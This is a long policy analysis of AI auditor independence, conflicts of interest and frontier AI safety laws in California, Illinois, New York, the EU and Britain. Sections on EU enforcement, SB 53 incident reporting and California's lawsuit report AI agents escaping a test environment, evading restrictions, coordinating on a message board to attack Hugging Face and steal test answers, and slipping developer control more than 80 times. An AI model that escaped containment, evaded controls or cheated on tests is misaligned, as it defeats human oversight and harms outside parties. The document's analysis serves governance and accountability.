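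They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much a reader can trust an audit's result. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and mainly assesses a particular system. They recommend this level as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, the auditor uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the company. They want the leading firms to reach this level soon.

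The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at the fourth level would have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company. So even a completely independent auditor who does the best work now possible could be deceived. If AI firms could no longer choose their auditors, they would have more reason to control what the auditors see.

The paper's safeguards for auditor independence include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people moving between AI firms and auditors. An "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

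Some of these safeguards may conflict with the paper's other aims. AI systems change so quickly that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews. But an auditor who is always present will get to know the people she is checking and may start to sympathise with them over their deadlines. Rotating the staff would reduce that risk, but it would also remove people who had just learned how the firm works.

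Several of the paper's many authors also have a conflict of interest. They work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason for some caution about the claim that so much auditing is necessary, but not for rejecting the safeguards, most of which would restrict auditors.

### Independence in the new laws

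California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Illinois had already gone further in July by requiring the largest developers to be audited every year from 2028.

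| | AB 1405, California | SB 813, California | Illinois audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses and pays? | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Clauses closest to rules | No auditing of one's own work, and no job talks with the firm during the audit | No fee that depends on the result | No auditor that shares a financial interest with the firm |
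| Clauses closest to principles | No interest likely to impair independence, and a duty of impartial judgement | Freedom from the firm's control, and proper management of conflicts | Demonstrated competence |
| What can happen to a lax auditor? | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of IVO status | No licence to lose |

AB 1405 combines a broad principle with detailed rules. An auditor may not check a firm if she has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" her independence. The detailed rules cover the most obvious cases. For example, the auditing company may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the firm with material responsibility for what the audit covers. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as a prohibited interest.

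The legislature weakened one of the rules. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the firm for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars her from seeking or accepting a job only while she is taking part in the audit, so she could ask the firm for one days after finishing her report. The general principle might cover an auditor who hoped for such a job throughout the audit, but an investigator would have to establish that she did.

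The law is also limited to audits of the controls that a firm needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack may fall outside that definition, so the independence standards might not apply to the evaluator who ran it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the standards by following their own profession's code, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

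SB 813 allows an IVO to accept payment from the firm at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rule is easy to check and addresses the most direct form of pressure. But like the 2008 agreement on credit ratings, it still lets a dissatisfied firm pay in full and choose a different verifier next time.

An early draft of the law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered firms a large reward for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Firms therefore gain less from a lenient audit, but they also have less reason to seek an audit at all.

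Governor Gavin Newsom sped up both laws with Executive Order N-9-26, which he signed on 18 September. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029, as Mondaq notes. Newsom also used the order to ask experts whether California should place independent monitors inside AI labs.

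The expert group's recommendations came out on 18 November. The group wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the group also wants IVOs to be licensed, and the state to be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise.

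The group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to firms, which would copy the part of the Gujarat reform that stopped factories from choosing their auditors. Payment might not change as much. The group proposed funding a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which suggests it expected firms to keep paying. The state could still collect those fees and pass them on to the auditors.

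None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models.

Illinois has the opposite problem, because it has required the audits before deciding who is fit to carry them out. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski point out that the law provides no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. Their company sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a recognised profession, but they are right that Illinois has no licence to take away from a lax auditor.

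They also argue that many evaluation labs have research relationships with AI firms, and that the law forbids such relationships. The second claim seems too strong, because a lab might study a firm's models for years without sharing a financial interest with it. Officials will have to decide where research ends and a financial interest begins, so they would be interpreting the apparently clear rule much as they would a principle.

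The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a pending federal bill, would write testing requirements into national law. It has supporters in both parties, including the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it.

Compulsory audits may also change how firms treat auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits from being done just for show. They may both be right, since firms are less likely to volunteer information in an audit they resent, but can arrange an easy one if they choose it themselves.

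### Should verifiers compete?

Some people want verifiers to compete because they think competition would lead to better tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes that the government set safety goals and license several independent verification organisations (IVOs). AI developers that chose to join the scheme would get partial protection from lawsuits if an IVO certified them. An IVO whose clients failed to meet the government's goals could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023, in which private regulators could also penalise developers.

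Private verifiers are attractive because they could hire scarce experts and improve their methods faster than a government agency could. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for private auditors because governments may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Freedman also hopes that independent verifiers would keep technical findings separate from political decisions.

Scholl thinks the verifiers would compete to be fast, cheap and no stricter than the government required. Suppose a delayed launch costs a firm $50 million, and a strict verifier is 20 percentage points more likely than a lenient one to insist on a delay. Choosing the lenient verifier saves the firm $10 million on average, which could easily exceed the verifier's fee.

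In some markets, customers limit this kind of competition. Someone buying a flat wants a strict fire inspection because she will live there. But as Scholl points out, AI companies and their customers don't bear all the risks of a dangerous model, so some customers may prefer a verifier that approves useful features quickly.

The threat of losing a licence might not be enough either. Suppose a verifier has a licence worth $50 million and earns $5 million from a client that will leave if the verifier is strict. If the state has a 2% chance of catching a lenient verdict and revoking the licence, leniency costs the verifier $1 million on average but keeps the $5 million from the client. If the chance is 20%, leniency costs $10 million on average, so the verifier is better off being strict.

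However, a state with only three or four licensed verifiers may be reluctant to close one. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. An auditor with a bad reputation can sometimes lose its clients, as Arthur Andersen did, but that happened after the disaster of the energy company Enron's collapse.

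Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to avoid this, because auditors there could earn more by being accurate even though the factories did not choose them. A state could similarly give more AI work to verifiers whose findings were confirmed when someone else repeated the tests. Verifiers would still compete, but to satisfy the state instead of the firms.

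The state would need a way to tell which verifiers were accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a government laboratory could plant a flaw in a model and give copies to several verifiers. A verifier that missed the flaw would get fewer assignments. This would be a better test of whether verifiers could find the kinds of flaw that officials had thought to plant than of whether they could find unexpected dangers.

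Insurers might also be a good choice to pay for audits, because they lose money when a product they have insured causes harm. In 1894, when faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings, an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. But some insurers have refused to cover AI because of the uncertainty about it, so those insurers have no reason yet to pay for strict audits.

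### Are there enough independent experts?

Few qualified people work outside the AI firms, so auditors may struggle to assemble a competent team. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but would have to hire people who understand the models. Evaluation labs have those people but usually do less of the formal checking that a compliance audit involves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia, which would let an accounting firm and an evaluation lab combine their skills. The consortium would then also have to manage the lab's ties to AI firms.

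A strict independence rule shrinks the pool of auditors less if it applies firm by firm. Suppose 100 outsiders could lead a serious safety audit, and three AI firms have each recently employed a different 20 of them. A rule against checking a recent employer leaves 80 people available for each firm, while a rule against having recently worked for any AI firm leaves 40. California's 12-month rule applies firm by firm, which seems sensible in such a small field.

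The narrower 12-month rule wouldn't stop a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares from auditing Anthropic, even though she could profit if her audit delayed Anthropic's next launch. To stop her, the state would have to rely on AB 1405's broader principle. A specific ban on auditors holding shares in any AI firm would be easier to enforce and would exclude only people who can't or won't sell their shares.

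Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would be a mistake. In Gujarat, auditors with the same backgrounds and habits became much more truthful once the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. Earlier psychological research, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, suggests instead that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Given the Gujarat results, strict rules about who selects and pays auditors may achieve more than strict rules about where they once worked.

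A pollution auditor in Gujarat probably didn't expect a factory to offer her a far better job later, but an evaluator of frontier models might well hope for one from an AI firm. California could restore the 12-month ban on joining the audited firm, but good evaluators might then avoid audit work. A central fund could pay them for the months they had to wait.

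## What do AI laws require of the firms themselves?

In California, and from January 2027 in New York, an auditor would mostly check a firm against a safety framework the firm wrote itself. The European Union sets broad duties in a statute and adds detail through a voluntary code. Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers.

Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent catastrophes, and the laws cover conflicts of interest only in passing. But a safety law can affect those conflicts, for example by specifying who approves a release or by protecting an employee who objects to it.

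### Europe's broad duties and voluntary code

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. A provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act states these duties as principles and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who at the firm should decide.

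The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. The Act's duties bind firms whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can point to it to show that they comply, while other firms must persuade the Commission in some other way. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

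Incident reporting is one example of how the code makes the Act more specific. The Act requires firms to report "without undue delay," which could mean a day or a month. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so an official can check whether a report was late.

The code leaves more to the firm on releases. A signatory writes its own safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk to be within that level. It must also send the Commission a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market.

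The code comes closer than any of the American laws to treating commercial pressure as a problem. Signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, including oversight at the top, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture, according to the code, is that staff who assess risks have the incentives and independence to do so without bias. But this is only an example, so a firm that paid its safety testers a launch bonus could argue that its culture was healthy in other ways.

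### The AI Office's first months

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises firms' compliance, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a firm to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be roughly €10.7 billion.

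According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and has said these might intensify after August. Black recommended a similar approach for regulators that enforce principles, though negotiation is better suited to correcting a weak policy than to dealing with a dangerous release.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. A firm that gives a misleading answer can be fined.

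By then the AI Office had serious incidents to ask about. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped from an isolated test environment, and Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that both firms had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem.

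Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as early as December. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission's powers had led to no known finding or fine.

The Act may not cover what happened, because it has exemptions for research and the models were in internal testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The firms would have good reason to contest that reading, and the Commission's dispute with Google over the word "similar" suggests that such an argument could take a long time to settle.

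If a firm's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how firms must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A public body therefore chooses the evaluator, whereas California's and Illinois's audit laws leave that choice to the firm. This power may be the EU's most useful provision against conflicts of interest, although the Commission doesn't appear to have used it yet.

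### Self-written promises in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

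The framework must cover ten topics, including how the firm identifies dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that it does these things. The law requires the firm to address each topic but sets no standard for how well it does so, so a framework that gave the head of sales the final say on releases would apparently comply.

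SB 53 is most specific about minor matters. With each new model, a developer must publish the release date, the languages the model supports and a way for the public to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to name the person who approved the release or disclose whether that person's pay depended on it. A British bank, by contrast, must identify the manager responsible for each important area of its business.

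Letting firms write the detail saves the state from drafting technical rules that might soon go out of date, but it moves the conflict of interest to the drafting stage. Firms have a reason to promise little, because they may be penalized for breaking the commitments they make.

A firm can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law seems to allow a firm whose framework would block a launch to revise the framework, launch, and publish its justification a few weeks later. Journalists and rivals would then see what the firm had done, which is some deterrent.

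The financial deterrent is weak. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier illustration, delaying a launch cost a firm $50 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, that firm would save money by breaking its framework unless a court found at least 50 violations.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

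OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said its tests suggested that the model lacked this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

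OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it wrote the promise, interpreted it, chose the tests that decided whether it applied, and earned money from the release. The ambiguity also helped OpenAI, as a vague accounting standard helps a manager who wants to report a particular profit. A regulator with authority to interpret the framework could have settled the question before the launch, but SB 53 doesn't create one.

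The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public outcome appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Do firms keep their promises?

Before these laws, firms made many safety promises that nobody could enforce. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made from 2023 onward. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them.

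The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about its measures, and companies have some reason to keep those secret. So the study can't establish how many promises firms broke, but it does show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether firms had kept them. SB 53 was meant to reduce that problem by making firms publish more.

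A promise can also be easy to keep because it is undemanding. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. The paper calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks, so firms could have promised more, even if the criteria are too strict for a new technology.

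KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, recently warned that many of them were quietly weakening their safety commitments. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly because a firm has to publish material changes, but it doesn't stop a firm from lowering its standards.

### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An official from the office told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, though it looks like an obvious candidate. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

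Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the definition of a reportable incident could exclude a security incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

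A firm could dispute each part of that definition. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or just used every means available. OpenAI was running a hacking test, but it hadn't designed the test to make its models attack another company. Nobody was hurt, so the link to a future catastrophe is arguable. A firm would have to settle these questions itself to know whether it had to report, and officials would need the report to judge whether it had decided correctly.

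Arnold and Llerena want firms to report anything likely to change what officials believe about the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. This duty would be closer to a principle than to a detailed rule, much like the FCA's existing Principle 11 on openness with regulators. Arnold and Llerena also prefer regular reports to reports tied to a launch, because a firm with a launch date has a reason to rush its assessment.

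OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. In August it also asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His two claims rest on much older and broader law than SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one is for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

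The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In effect, he alleged that commercial interests had distorted the company's safety judgments.

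OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit resembles the FSA's case against Citigroup, in which a broad duty applied to conduct that the detailed rules did not cover. It could also achieve more than a case under SB 53, which provides only for a penalty, because Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

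He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading safety statement once for each of a million users. OpenAI can fairly object that it could not have known in advance which penalty it was risking, and such uncertainty is the usual complaint against principles-based oversight.

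The suit comes four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. An attorney general who learns about a firm through subpoenas is in a much weaker position than a regulator whose staff visit it regularly.

### New York's oversight office

New York's legislature originally passed a bolder law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This principle governed the release decision itself, and violations would have carried penalties of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

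Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained in her memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint had some merit, since firms and courts could disagree widely about which risks are unreasonable. But the amendments dropped the ban on dangerous releases instead of making it more specific, and copied most of California's law.

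Like California's SB 53, the final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes firms publish a framework and follow it. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring firms to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. But the two laws define such incidents identically, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with Hugging Face.

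The more important difference is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, let the office make regulations and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could therefore ask for reports on near misses without a new law, though a firm might challenge such a request for going beyond the Act.

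Large developers must share the cost of running the office. The payments are compulsory, so a firm can't reduce them in response to a strict regulator. Firms must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a firm can choose any reasonable schedule as long as it informs the state.

Still, the Act gives the office no express power to enter a firm's premises, test a model or delay a release. The attorney general has to sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court would have to find at least 18 violations before these penalties could exceed the $50 million that a delayed launch might cost. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that private citizens can't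 sue under the Act.

### Ownership statements

New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of who owns it. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. A firm without a current statement may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state, but the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

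For a listed company such as Anthropic, the statement will probably reveal nothing, since Amazon and Google have agreed to limits on their stakes far below 50%. US securities law already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves, so the higher threshold leaves a smaller gap than it appears to. The statement will be more useful for OpenAI, which is still private.

Even then, the statement will disclose who owns the firm but not what the firm's officers own. Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so the statement wouldn't list him as an owner, and it wouldn't mention his stake in Helion. The office could try to require officers to disclose such holdings, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". A regulation requiring them to list their holdings in suppliers and partners would be short and easy to check. It is less clear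 whether those holdings have enough to do with safety to fall within the office's powers.

### Staff who report risks

Employees are often the only people who know that a firm cut a test short. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The firm may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

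The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the firm must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because a firm can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. Boeing's engineers worried about retaliation through pay and rankings, where the motive is just as hard to prove.

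SB 53's whistleblower protection has limits that would have mattered at OpenAI. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The law protects employees who warn managers, but only if they have reason to think the danger is catastrophic or the company is breaking the law. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who deny sharing confidential information with an outside researcher. If they had shared it, SB 53 would not have protected them, because it doesn't cover disclosures to outside researchers.

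Other employees who report a breach of SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. It would cover, for example, an engineer who isn't responsible for safety risks but discovers and reports that the company has ignored its framework.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell an employee who uses it, every month, what it is doing about her report. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing. That exception is the closest SB 53 comes to a recusal rule. It addresses the kind of conflict that got Jes Staley into trouble at Barclays, where he tried to identify the author of a letter about his own conduct.

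The exception for accused officers only removes the duty to send them the report. It does not forbid anyone to send it, so a chief executive could apparently still ask to see a complaint about himself. The exception also does not cover an officer who is not accused but would lose a large bonus if the complaint delayed a launch.

The final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has a secure tool for reports from people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the code of practice, another sign of a healthy risk culture is that a firm does not retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

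### Britain's principles without an AI regulator

Britain set out five principles in its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They are safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had and created no new legal duty for AI developers.

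Existing regulators can act when someone uses AI in an industry they already oversee. If a bank's chatbot steered customers towards expensive products, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could act against the bank under Principle 8. The FCA couldn't do much about the AI firm's decision to release the underlying model, because it doesn't supervise that firm. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test frontier models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily.

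The British approach therefore states principles but does not provide oversight. The accountability principle could in theory require an AI firm to keep commercial staff out of safety decisions, but no regulator is responsible for checking whether it does. Employees are somewhat better protected, because Britain's general whistleblowing law covers workers who disclose dangers to health and safety.

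In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the government has not adopted that plan. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in late November that humans must always keep control of AI, but indicated that international principles should come before British legislation, as Business Quarter reported in December 2026. This order is defensible because most frontier firms are based abroad and Britain alone has limited leverage over them. But international agreements are slow, and Britain fined banks and regulated Google's search engine without waiting for one.

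### Specificity and oversight compared

| Regime | How specific are the duties? | How strong is the oversight? | Largest specific penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Broad duties, with a code that fixes procedures and deadlines but lets firms set their own risk limits | Strong on paper, with access to models and power to recall them, but hardly tested | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
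| California's SB 53 | Detailed on what to publish, but firms write their own safety duties | Weak, with no dedicated regulator and enforcement only through lawsuits | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much like California's, but the oversight office can add detail | Moderate, with a dedicated office but no express power to inspect firms or stop a release | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
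| Britain's 2023 principles | Broad, and not binding on AI developers as such | Weak for frontier firms, which have no regulator of their own | None |

None of the four directly addresses officers' outside holdings. An executive can own part of a company that sells electricity or chips to his AI firm and help decide whether to buy from it without breaking any of these rules. The code's language about unbiased assessment might cover an executive whose outside stake affected a judgment about systemic risk, but not an ordinary purchase.

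US securities rules, not AI laws, cover such holdings. They require a listed company to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which an officer or director has a material interest. Anthropic has had to follow these rules since it went public. OpenAI, where the known conflicts of this kind are much larger, won't have to until it lists its shares.

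## Can an industry-funded standards body police its own members?

California's and New York's laws rely heavily on safety promises that AI firms write for themselves. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said outsiders should test the most capable models before release, but they disagreed about who should do it. Between June and September, the plans under discussion moved from a federal agency to a body the companies would set up themselves.

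### From a federal agency to a private authority

Dario Amodei made the strictest proposal in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for a regulator like the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected.

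OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator it proposed would have had no power to block a release. Sam Altman later argued for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likened the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would pay most of the body's costs. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models, test them for dangerous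 capabilities and signs of deception, and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Firms would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States.

Some press accounts made this plan sound stricter than it was. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) wrote that firms would submit models at least 30 days before release. Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which a firm could satisfy by submitting a model the day before release. TechCentral described a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis promised only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

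Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan. They had a practical reason to like it, because a published test would be more predictable than the process Anthropic faced in June. After the government intervened against it, the company needed two weeks to get its models back, in a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. TechCentral points out that the government could still intervene again under the plan.

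Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, but it then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards first.

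OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

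### What exists in December 2026

The Standards Authority is still being planned. Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of the year, while The Information's sources hoped for a launch by then or early in 2027. As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced an opening, a chief executive or a list of members.

Under the plan in September, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself or who could join, and nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards.

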